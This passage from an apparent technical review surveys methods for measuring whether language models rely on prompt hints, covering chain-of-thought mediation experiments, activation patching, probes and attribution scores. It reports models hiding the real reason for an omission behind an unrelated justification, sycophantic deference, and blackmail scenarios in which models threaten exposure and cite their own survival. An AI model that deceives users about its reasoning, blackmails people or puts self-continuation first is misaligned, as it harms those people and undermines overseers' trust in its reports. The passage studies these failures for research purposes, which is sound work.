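| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 8% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 8% | 14% | 1% |

Without a planted sentence, all three models included the item more than 99 percent of the time, so the planted text clearly affected the answer. The models' own reasoning may have less influence, since an explicit order to omit Einstein is stronger than most sentences in an ordinary chain of thought.

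The disclosure figures concern a later reply to the user, not the chain of thought, which contains the reason by design. They may be too low. There were as many follow-up questions as runs with a planted sentence, which suggests that the experimenters asked why the item was missing even when it was present. If none of the runs where the item was present counted as disclosures, R1's rate for plausible reasons would be about 63 percent of actual omissions, not 35 percent. The rate for extreme reasons would still be about 7 percent.

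In a case study, R1 explained itself differently depending on where the experimenters put an order to omit Abraham Lincoln. When the order was in the user's message, R1 replied that the user had told it to leave him out. When the order was in R1's reasoning, R1 treated the omission as its own decision and gave the user an unrelated justification. The system prompt described R1's reasoning as private, which may have encouraged this.

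### Freezing the text where the answer settles

Bürger and colleagues measured the direct effect at a carefully chosen point. They used a thyroid diagnosis task that Qwen3-8B could not solve without a chain of thought, and two facts that changed its diagnosis although its texts almost never credited them. One fact was the patient's sex, and the other was a note on possible use of the hormone thyroxine. The test has four steps:

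1. Take a text the model wrote without the fact, and force an immediate answer at 20 evenly spaced points.
2. Find the earliest point after which the most likely answer no longer changes.
3. Add the fact to the prompt, freeze the text up to that point and force an answer again.
4. Subtract the probability of the correct diagnosis without the fact from the probability with it.

The choice of point matters because the direct effect is close to zero at both ends of the text. Near the beginning, the model hasn't reasoned enough to reach the diagnosis with or without the fact. Near the end, the text often states the answer already, and the model repeats it. A researcher who measured only at the end would conclude that nearly all of the fact's effect passes through the text, when the text might only record a decision the model had already made.

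At the point where the answer settled, the average direct effect was about 7 percent of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine note. Because adding either fact that late did little, Bürger and colleagues conclude that most of its influence cannot be separated from the written reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues froze both the words of the text and the internal values that the model had computed for each token in the original run, a technique related to activation patching. Those values depend on the prompt, so adding a fact to the prompt would change them even if every word stayed the same, which would give the fact many more ways to have an effect. When they froze only the words, the direct effect was 8 percent for sex and 22 percent for the note. Zaman and Srivastava's definition describes the words-only version, so their direct effects may include some influence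 that passed through the internal values behind the text.

The remaining 86 to 93 percent combines the natural indirect effect with any interaction, as when a fact matters only if it is available both during the reasoning and at the end. To separate the two, Bürger and colleagues would have to move texts written *with* the fact into prompts without it. They also count an effect as direct only if the fact changes the answer in a single pass through the network. An effect that takes even a few more written words counts as going through the text.

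The cutting rule also favors a small direct effect because it picks a point where the model has just settled on an answer, which makes the answer harder to change. The effect rises between the two ends of the text, so an earlier cut might give a larger figure in some runs. The rule is reasonable, but a different rule would give different percentages.

Bürger and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer in individual texts mostly rose in a sudden jump, unlike the curves in *Thought Branches*. The two findings needn't conflict, because Bürger and colleagues forced an immediate answer, while Macar and colleagues let the model continue reasoning. Small nudges could gradually change the answer the model is likely to reach, well before they change the answer it would give if forced to stop reasoning.

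### Text the model would not have written

Splicing text into a chain of thought puts a model in a position it might never have reached by itself. Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters in scenarios where a model can threaten to expose private information. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from a different run of the same model. For comparison, they sampled many next sentences from the model itself and chose ones with the intended meaning.

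The borrowed and handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while the resampled ones sometimes eliminated the threats. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of handwritten sentences had no visible effect even on the text just after them, compared with 11 percent of resampled ones. Some of the difference may come from content, because sentences chosen for a similar meaning can still differ in force. But the result is a good reason not to conclude that text has no influence just because editing it didn't change the decision.

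Mediation experiments splice in whole texts that the same model wrote for nearly the same prompt, so the mismatch is usually milder. It is still worth checking by calculating how probable the text written with the hint is under the prompt without it. If the text is extremely improbable, the model may treat it as an error and backtrack, in which case the experiment will underestimate the indirect effect.

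### Carrying a hint's influence without disclosing it

The main limit of mediation analysis is that all of a hint's influence on the answer can pass through a chain of thought that never mentions the hint. An indirect effect requires only that the hint change which chains of thought the model tends to write, and that the answer depend on the chain of thought.

If the professor's hint doubles the rate of B only by making the word "but" more likely, as in the greenhouse example, the direct effect is zero and the whole effect passes through the text. Suppose a reader initially gives a 50 percent chance that the prompt contained the hint, then sees one of the arguments for B. Since the argument is twice as likely with the hint, the reader should raise that probability to 67 percent. The reader could have reached the same 67 percent from the letter B alone.

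When a hint affects the answer through the chain of thought, the text isn't a mere rationalization, but that is little reassurance to someone who reads it to find out what influenced the model. The hint has slanted the argument itself, whereas if it had acted only at the end, the model might have made the same argument without it.

Readers can't easily spot where that happens. In one math solution that Du and colleagues examined, two steps both began with the thought that there might be an error somewhere. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models did poorly when asked to pick out the consequential steps. Models trained for the task reached about half of the attainable score on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 percent on those with right answers.

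A prominent reason in the chain of thought can also have very little effect on the decision. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival mattered more than other considerations. Macar and colleagues resampled the text until it contained no similar statement, which took only a few attempts, and the models' decisions hardly changed. Sentences that planned the threat had more influence.

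## Interventions on the network's internal activations

Researchers can move a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing its input, from one run to another instead of moving text. This shows which parts of the network carry a hint's effect.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced mediation analysis of this kind to language models in a study of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They treated single neurons and attention heads (components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones) as mediators. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the nurse sentence but gave one component the value it had for the man sentence. To measure the direct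 effect, they switched to the man sentence but kept the component at its value for the nurse sentence.

Computing the probabilities for one token involves no random draws, so for a single step an experimenter can observe both potential outcomes.

### Copying one component's values

Suppose the model must answer the greenhouse question immediately, without a chain of thought. It gives A 40 percent and B 30 percent without the hint, and 25 and 60 percent with it. *Activation patching* then has four steps:

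1. Run the model without the hint and save its activations.
2. Run it with the hint and record the new probabilities.
3. Run it with the hint again, but replace one component's output with the value saved in step 1, and let the rest of the network continue.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back toward A.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, use a normalized score for the last step. Let Δ be the score (or logit) of A minus that of B, before the softmax. Then

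normalized score = (Δ_patched − Δ_hint) / (Δ_plain − Δ_hint)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully reversed the shift. At a temperature of one, Δ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so Δ_plain is ln(40/30), or 0.29, and Δ_hint is ln(25/60), or −0.88. If the patch leaves A and B at 35 percent each, Δ_patched is 0 and the score is about 0.75. The same patch reverses 83 percent of the effect if we measure only the probability of B, so scores based on different measures aren't comparable.

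This patch removes part of the hint's effect. The opposite patch copies a value from the run with the hint into the run without it, to see whether that component can restore the effect by itself. The two can give very different results:

| How two components carry the hint | Remove one | Restore one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Little change | Full effect |
| Both are needed | Effect disappears | Little change |

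Wang and colleagues patched activations at one critical layer, both to remove the influence of a user's wrong opinion and to introduce it. In a Llama model, removing it reduced agreement with the opinion by 36 percent, and introducing it raised agreement to 47 percent. However, patching a whole layer is little help in identifying which component matters. Near the end of the network, such a patch has to change the output, because the last token's activations there already contain the answer.

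### Where a user's opinion enters

Chen, Ying and colleagues looked for individual attention heads in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

The study's most useful addition was a control without any opinion, which swapped the labels of two options so that the correct answer moved from D to B. The model's output changes to B with either the opinion or the label swap, but B is correct only in the control. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the last token's activations from the plain run into the control had almost no effect before layer 17, while patching them into the run with the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model selects an answer. Without the control,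 it would be easy to mistake heads that output answers for heads that carry opinions.

Disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on the plain questions. In the Mistral and Gemma models, the effect was spread across more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user described the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element") without using any of its words, so these heads do more than copy a letter. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten did. A detector built on the first set of heads could miss this kind of pressure.

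*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines a later stage of the process, using persuasive passages on four model families. In a Llama 3 model, one attention head in layer 17 had an unusually large effect. It copies whichever option it attends to, and persuasion works mainly by redirecting its attention. Patching only the attention pattern raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for patching the head's whole output. A small trained correction to such heads raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and left about 95 percent of decisions on neutral prompts unchanged.

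*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* tried to transfer the influence of a physician's hint by adding to the model's activations instead of replacing them. For each medical question, it subtracted the late-layer activations without the hint from those with it, then added the difference to the activations in a run without the hint. This switched 63 to 82 percent of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference over all questions switched at most 7 percent, no more than adding a random vector did. The paper concludes that the signal depends on each question's content.

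A simpler explanation is that, by that layer, the difference may mostly encode a change of answer, such as from C to B. Averaging over questions with different answer letters would largely cancel out such changes. The late heads described by Chen, Ying and colleagues encode whichever answer the model is about to give, which fits this explanation. If so, the patch would transfer the result of the physician's influence without showing how it arose.

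The models in all these experiments answered without a chain of thought, so the results show how an opinion can change an answer but not how it shapes a written argument.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, includes one case that involves written reasoning. The paper studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using *attribution graphs*. To make one, the researchers replace the network's neurons with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept, and trace which features influenced which others on a single prompt. Because the graph describes this replacement model, they test the main findings from the graph by suppressing the same features in the original model.

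The user asked for a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly, but it gave the value as 0.8. In the graph, 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find the intermediate value it needed, then presented the steps in the usual order.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one. Haiku could solve the square root of 0.64, and on that problem it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

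The evidence of reliance is strong for this prompt because the graph, the suppression tests and the changed hints all agree. It is much harder to know how often the method would work on other prompts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and for this one they already had a clear guess about what they would find. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the user's answer. Other parts of the computation end up in "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. A hint may therefore have mattered even if the graph shows no path from it to the answer.

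### Information that is present but unused

Looking for information in the network takes much less compute than intervening on it. The *logit lens* applies the network's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to show which tokens those activations make most likely. Zaman and Srivastava used it on chains of thought that contained no hint words. At some positions, they found hint-related tokens such as "professor" among the top five candidates, often near the word "answer", after "however" or at the start of a numbered step. In Llama 3.2 3B, this signal was strongest between layers 20 and 25.

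Zaman and Srivastava selected these positions because a hint token had ranked in the top five there, so the peaks don't show how common such traces are. We should also expect some trace when the prompt mentions a professor. They acknowledge that the lens can't show whether the text affected the answer, so they added mediation experiments.

Probes have the same weakness because, as Vig and colleagues point out, a network's activations may contain information by coincidence without the network using it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, for example, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to identify the hinted option from activations at the end of chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. In two of three models, the probes were more than 86 percent accurate, and accuracy remained high when the model had not followed the hint.

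Other studies probe the activations for the answer itself. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could often predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer near the start of its reasoning on easy exam questions, long before a judge reading the text could. Asked about the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90 percent. On harder science questions, the probe and the judge improved at about the same rate.

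These questions contained no hints, so an answer that settles early doesn't show that the model relied on one. The model may already know the answer. It is also not always clear when an answer has settled. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains of thought short at each sentence and looked for the largest jump in the model's confidence, which came around the middle on average. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counted an answer as settled only when that forced answer and all later ones were correct, and found that models usually reached this point near the end.

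*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) followed its logit-lens results with an intervention to test whether the model used the information the lens had detected. It removed the direction associated with the answer token from the activations, which changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 percent of cases for one model and task. This shows that the direction affected the answer, but the test wouldn't distinguish an answer the model knew from one it copied from a hint, because both might depend on that direction.

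A probe's failure to find the correct answer can also be misleading. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, a probe trained to detect the correct letter without hints fell to about 5 percent accuracy when a physician's hint changed the model's answer, far below the 25 percent expected by chance. The paper takes this as proof that the hint erased the correct answer. However, when a model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to give, so the probe may have learned to detect the upcoming answer instead. It would then predict the hinted letter whenever the hint changed the model's answer, even if the correct answer was still represented elsewhere. Sun and colleagues could still distinguish correct options from persuasive ones in the activations at the option tokens, and their correction recovered many of the right answers.

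### How a patch can mislead

Removing a component may have no effect because another takes over. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this the Hydra effect. Suppose one head normally carries the professor's opinion, and a second does so only when the first is inactive. Patching the first head would make it look irrelevant, just as the but-for test misses the actual cause in cases of preemption. Patching groups of heads together helps, as does holding later components fixed so they can't compensate.

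An intervention can also change the answer by making the network malfunction, which could be mistaken for reliance on the cue. A patched run combines one component's output from one prompt with everything else from another, a state the network might never reach by itself. Lindsey and colleagues make a more extreme change, setting features to negative multiples of their original values. Two good checks are to try random changes of the same size and to measure accuracy on prompts without the hint. Sun and colleagues' correction passed the first check, since random corrections of the same size did almost nothing.

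A less obvious problem is that patching part of a component's output can change the answer even when patching the whole output would not. Suppose the output is a pair of numbers, (u, w). The hint changes u from 0 to 1, but nothing later in the network depends on u. The answer depends on w, which is 0 with or without the hint, so copying the whole pair from the run with the hint has no effect. Now suppose a researcher copies only the part along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the runs is (1, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (½, ½). The patch therefore sets w to ½, a value it had in neither run, and the answer may change.

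The researcher would wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the hint's effect, when the patch has activated a dormant route. One warning sign is a partial patch that works when the full patch doesn't. Sun and colleagues' main result doesn't have this problem, because patching the head's entire output also restored the correct answer.

Every patch depends on a comparison prompt. If that prompt omits the professor's sentence, the patch removes the opinion, the mention of a letter and the effect of having an extra sentence all at once. Sun and colleagues isolate the persuasion better by replacing the persuasive passage with a neutral sentence. A comparison in which the professor names A would isolate the choice of letter but hide any effect of having a professor in the prompt.

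The position of the hint also matters. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it raised sycophancy in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. A circuit found with one prompt layout may therefore be weaker or absent with another.

### Could internal evidence label a single run?

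Comparing prompts can't establish whether a single run relied on a cue, because the same run without the cue never happened. Internal evidence comes from the run itself, so it is more likely to settle the question, at least for some meanings of "relied on".

In the earlier example, the model follows "the most abundant greenhouse gas" with "but" 60 percent of the time with the hint and 30 percent without it. If a patch that removes the professor's opinion at this point in one run lowers the probability of "but" from 60 to 30 percent, that is evidence that the opinion was influencing the model at that step. The drop doesn't depend on which random number the sampler drew, so this method avoids the odd results of the same-seed test.

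The patch can't show whether the model would have written "but" anyway, so it could support the label "used the hint" but not "would have answered differently". In a real chain of thought, the experimenter would also have to repeat the test at thousands of tokens. If the hint works through many small effects, each might be too weak to detect.

A probe would take far less compute. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran three small models at a temperature of zero, with and without hints, and trained probes on the results. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer and "aligned" if it gave that answer with and without the hint. At the end of the chain of thought, their probes distinguished the two better than GPT-5-nano could from the full text. Before the model had written anything, probes could partly predict which responses would be motivated. Given one motivated response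 and one other, they ranked the motivated one higher 65 to 82 percent of the time.

These labels apply a but-for test to a single pair of runs, so they have the problems of both the test and the reliance on one pair. By definition, the model would have chosen the hinted option without the hint in aligned cases but not in motivated ones. A probe could therefore also succeed by detecting how plausible the model finds the option, without detecting any influence from the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes depend on play any causal role.

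Before anyone used such a probe to label single runs, it should pass several tests:

- It should rarely flag the same wrong answers in runs without a hint, or in runs with an irrelevant sentence in its place.
- It should flag models that researchers have deliberately trained to depend on a hint, including when the hint is correct.
- Removing the hint's signal should lower the probability of the hinted answer much more in flagged runs than in unflagged ones.
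- It should work on kinds of hint that were absent from its training data.

A probe that passed could justify a positive label with a known error rate. A negative label would need more evidence, because the hint might have acted through a route that the probe doesn't cover, just as "Are you sure?" bypasses the heads that carry explicit opinions. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their graphs, and say that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

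## Attribution scores for parts of the prompt

An *attribution score* is the share of a model's output that a method assigns to one part of the input. For the greenhouse prompt and the answer B, a method might give the professor's sentence 0.5 and divide the rest among the question and the options. A researcher can compute these scores for one prompt and one response without sampling more text, so they look like labels for single answers. How the scores relate to reliance depends on the method.

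### Four ways to compute a score

Let F be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of answer B, and let x_i be the numbers that represent token i when it enters the network. The simplest score is *gradient times input*:

score_i = x_i · ∂F/∂x_i

The gradient describes how F responds to tiny changes in x_i. If F has leveled off, the gradient can be close to zero even though removing the token would change F a lot. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, to the real input:

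IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

These scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*.

*Leave-one-out* removes one part of the prompt and records how much F falls. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, add the parts in every possible order and average the change in output when part i arrives. If v(S) is the output with only the parts in S present, and n is the number of parts, then

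φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. Shapley values are complete too. The exact calculation needs the output for every subset, as *TokenShapley* (2025) notes. For 30 parts that is more than a billion subsets, so researchers usually sample some of them.

### When either the hint or the model's knowledge is enough

Suppose again that the professor names A, and that either the hint H or the model's own knowledge K would be enough on its own to produce A. Then v is 0 when neither is present and 1 otherwise.

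| Order of arrival | Hint adds | Knowledge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hint, then knowledge | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge, then hint | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |

Leave-one-out gives both parts of the prompt a score of 0, because removing either one alone doesn't change the answer. Gradient methods can give different scores. If F = H + K − HK, both gradients are 0 at H = K = 1, so gradient times input also gives each part 0. Integrated gradients gives each part ½, because each gradient is 1 − α along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where H = K = α, and that averages to ½.

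A leave-one-out score of 0 means that, by the but-for test, the model didn't rely on the hint. The Shapley value of ½ is closer to Halpern's modified definition, under which the hint is part of a cause, but it isn't the probability that the hint caused the answer. Two inputs that are both needed for the answer also get Shapley values of ½ each, but their leave-one-out scores are 1 each, so reporting both scores would distinguish this case from one where either input is enough. Neither score can distinguish an agreeing hint from one that would take effect only if the model's reasoning failed, because v is the same for both.

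In practice, a researcher can delete the professor's sentence but not the model's knowledge, which is stored in the network's weights. K therefore stays fixed at 1, so the hint adds nothing in any order and its Shapley value also falls to 0.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found this effect in real models. They fine-tuned three open models on cybersecurity documents, then scored prompts that mixed passages from those documents with passages the models hadn't been trained on. Fine-tuning lowered the scores from the three methods based on the response's probability, and it changed how all four methods ranked the passages. Agreement between the rankings before and after was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When the scores were used to tell the two kinds of passage apart, they were right at most 52 percent of the time, compared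 with 50 percent by chance.

A low score for a known passage is correct under the but-for test, because removing the passage would change nothing, but Trinh and colleagues treat it as an error. Their labels also record where a passage came from, not whether the model read it in the prompt or remembered it, so the near-chance result is hard to interpret. The falling scores are more useful, because they mean the model may have used a hint even if the hint's score is low.

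### From a score to a prediction

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that we can't in general infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the output doesn't depend on the feature. People often make both inferences. The theorem covers every method that is complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-based methods, have both properties.

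Even with a single feature, two functions can have the same attribution score but respond differently to a small change in the input. Suppose the baseline is 0, the actual input is 1, F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. Completeness fixes the score at 1, whether F rises steadily from 0 to 1 or climbs to 2 halfway and then falls back to 1. But a small increase from the actual input would probably raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second.

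By the theorem, for any two ways a model might behave near the input, there are models that behave in those ways and share the same score. A test based on the score alone therefore isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem applies when the class of models is flexible enough to include such behaviors, as neural networks are, and the baseline extends outside the neighborhood of interest. It is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more informative for trained networks. But in experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data.

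Attribution scores can still measure the effect of masking the professor's sentence. If the baseline is the same prompt with only that sentence masked, the scores of its tokens must add up to that effect. But the total can't be used to predict how the model would respond to a different change, such as the professor naming C instead. To find that out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. In one of their examples, reliably checking ten features takes about 20,000 evaluations, but testing a few specific hints takes far fewer prompts.

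### Attention weights

Attention weights set how much information the network brings from each earlier token, but researchers disagree about whether they can serve as ready-made attribution scores. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that they don't explain predictions, because they correlated poorly with other importance measures and very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights independently of the parameters that compute them. They also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one.

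A high attention weight on "professor" shows only that information moved from that word, not that it affected the answer. Attention weights can still be useful inputs to an attribution method. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains such a method, which consistently outperforms both a plain average of the weights and a gradient method.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

The best way to test an attribution method is on a model known to depend on a particular cue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that human annotations can't establish this dependence, because they record what people consider evidence and not what the model used.

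Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in three datasets of film reviews and online comments. They inserted special tokens into copies of some texts and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In the others, the label depended on whether a second token was also present or on the order of two tokens. Models trained on the modified data scored at least 99.7 percent on test texts whose labels followed the shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent. This is strong evidence that the models trained on the modified data used the planted tokens.

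The table gives the range of precision across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For a shortcut with k tokens, precision is the share of the k top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
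| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.14–0.79 | 0.67–1.00 |

Gradient size, the method that did best on BERT, can't distinguish tokens that support the answer from tokens that oppose it. It was also among the weakest methods on the LSTM when the shortcut needed two tokens. A researcher therefore can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on a different model or on a more complicated cue.

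Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a similar test on images that included the case where the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained some models to depend on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. For hand X-rays with a tag, the average similarity was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, but it was also 0.46 to 0.61 for normal models that ignored the tag. On photographs of dogs, plain gradients matched the ideal map better for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

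In the same study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers for deployment on a five-point scale. Those who saw attribution maps gave the defective model a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible planted signals, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. A follow-up, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanation methods can detect unknown signals. For hints, false alarms are the more immediate concern. A high score for the professor's sentence is weak evidence that the model relied on it until the same method has given a low score on a model that ignores professors.

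*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* applies integrated gradients to a cue much like the professor's. An invented expert endorses a wrong option, and the model answers without a chain of thought. The paper measures the share of positive attribution that falls on text about the expert instead of on the question. In 29 of 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, this share was higher when the model deferred to the expert than when it answered correctly, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. When models deferred, the expert's claim received more attribution than the expert's credentials.

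This fits the idea that models which defer rely on the expert's claim, but part of the difference in scores could come from a matching letter. The scores are calculated for whichever letter the model chose, and that letter appears in the expert's sentence when the model defers but not when it answers correctly. Scoring the same letter in both groups, and adding a control sentence that mentions the letter without endorsing it, would help to separate the two explanations.

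### Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same words?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, use Shapley values to compare an answer with its explanation. Their measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to each token of the explanation. It turns these values into shares,

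r_i = φ_i / Σ_j |φ_j|

then averages the shares over the tokens of the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares, from −1 to 1. For 11 open models on five tasks, average scores were mostly close to zero. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tended to score higher than the base versions. On one inference task with a chain of thought, Mistral 7B went from −0.11 to 0.18.

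CC-SHAP doesn't require a judge or edited prompts, but Parcalabescu and Frank argue that it measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A network could produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes that respond to the same words. They make the same objection to earlier tests, which disagreed widely. On the same inference task, from 1 to 65 percent of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test.

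They do consider similar contributions necessary for faithfulness, but even that is doubtful when the prompt contains a hint. Suppose the professor's sentence accounts for 80 percent of the answer and the question for 20 percent. If the hint also slants the argument in the explanation, the explanation might have the same shares, and CC-SHAP would be 1, the maximum, although the text never mentions the professor. A more open explanation might discuss the gases at length before admitting that it defers to the professor. If the professor's sentence accounted for 30 percent of that explanation and the question for 70 percent, the score would be only 0.61. CC-SHAP depends on which words influenced the explanation, but a reader needs to know which influences it reports.

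### Tracing a hint through the written text

Once a chain of thought ends with "The best answer is B", the final letter depends almost entirely on that line. A method that measures only how each part of the prompt affects the letter will therefore give the professor's hint a score close to zero, even if the hint shaped the argument.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this by scoring how much each piece of generated text depends on the prompt and on all the text before it. Their graphs connect pieces of text, while those of Lindsey and colleagues connect features inside the network. The scores for each piece add up to 1, and the method multiplies them along each path and then adds the paths together. Suppose 5 percent of the influence on the answer comes directly from the hint and 95 percent comes from the argument,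 and 30 percent of the influence on the argument comes from the hint. The hint's total share is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30, or about 34 percent. Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 percent over direct attribution.

The same idea helps in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a response back through each earlier turn by the assistant. On TauBench, a set of agent conversations, this tracing raised the share of true sources found from 18 to 87 percent for two attention-based scores. Combining shares along a path assumes that influence always passes down the chain, but it doesn't in the boulder and hiker example, or when the model rejects a hint.

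In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove each sentence of the prompt and each written step in turn, and measure the change in log-probability of every later step. To validate these attribution scores, they removed the highest-ranked pieces first and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. For a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, their method scored 231 on grade-school math problems (higher is better), and the closest existing method scored 196. When the model itself was prompted to rank the pieces by importance, its rankings scored at most 107, so it was much less accurate than either method at identifying what its text depended on.

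*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the log-probability of a whole response changes when the prompt tokens are masked, and assigns each token a positive or negative share of that change. Its tests included "needle in a haystack" tasks, which hide a fact among distracting text. With Qwen3-8B, it recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the hidden evidence than FlashTrace, an earlier method. It also did better on most deletion tests, though not on the task that asked for eight facts at once.

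These results show that the methods can find text that a response needs. They are weaker evidence that the methods can find redundant hints, because a model can't retrieve a hidden fact without the needle. Trinh and colleagues add that deletion tests favor methods based on deletion. In their comparison, the methods ranked differently on a measure that also included whether answers stayed correct.

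### Baselines and correlated tokens

Every score depends on a comparison prompt, as patching does. Replacing the tokens of the professor's sentence with end-of-text markers, as Liang and colleagues do, keeps the length but makes the prompt unlike anything a user would write. A hint could score high against that prompt and near zero against one that omits the sentence, even if both calculations are correct.

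Leave-one-out scores can also mislead when tokens carry the same information. If the professor's sentence and a metadata tag both point to B, and either is enough, both score zero. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can depend on different members of a correlated pair. That matters less to someone studying one fixed model, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. For hints, that means removing the professor's whole sentence at once, and removing every cue that points to B together before concluding that none of them mattered.

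### One response among many

Most of these methods hold the response fixed. When a method scores a whole response, the total for the professor's sentence is

Δ = log P(response | hint) − log P(response | no hint)

If the hint raises the probability of "but" from 30 to 60 percent and changes nothing else, Δ is log 2, or 0.69. The excess fraction can be computed for any event, including the production of this exact text, for which it is 1 − e^(−Δ), or one half here. So at least half of the runs that produce this text with the hint would have produced a different text without it.

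This still doesn't provide the label that repeated sampling couldn't, because a text that differs only by a comma counts as different even if it also ends in B. Irrelevant sentences also raise Δ. The average of Δ over responses sampled with the sentence in place is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative and accumulates over tokens. If a neutral sentence contributes 0.01 per token on average, Δ will be about 10 after 1,000 tokens. The formula would then attribute more than 99.99 percent of such texts to the sentence, even if it had no effect on the answer. A hint's score therefore needs to be compared with the score for a neutral sentence of the same length.

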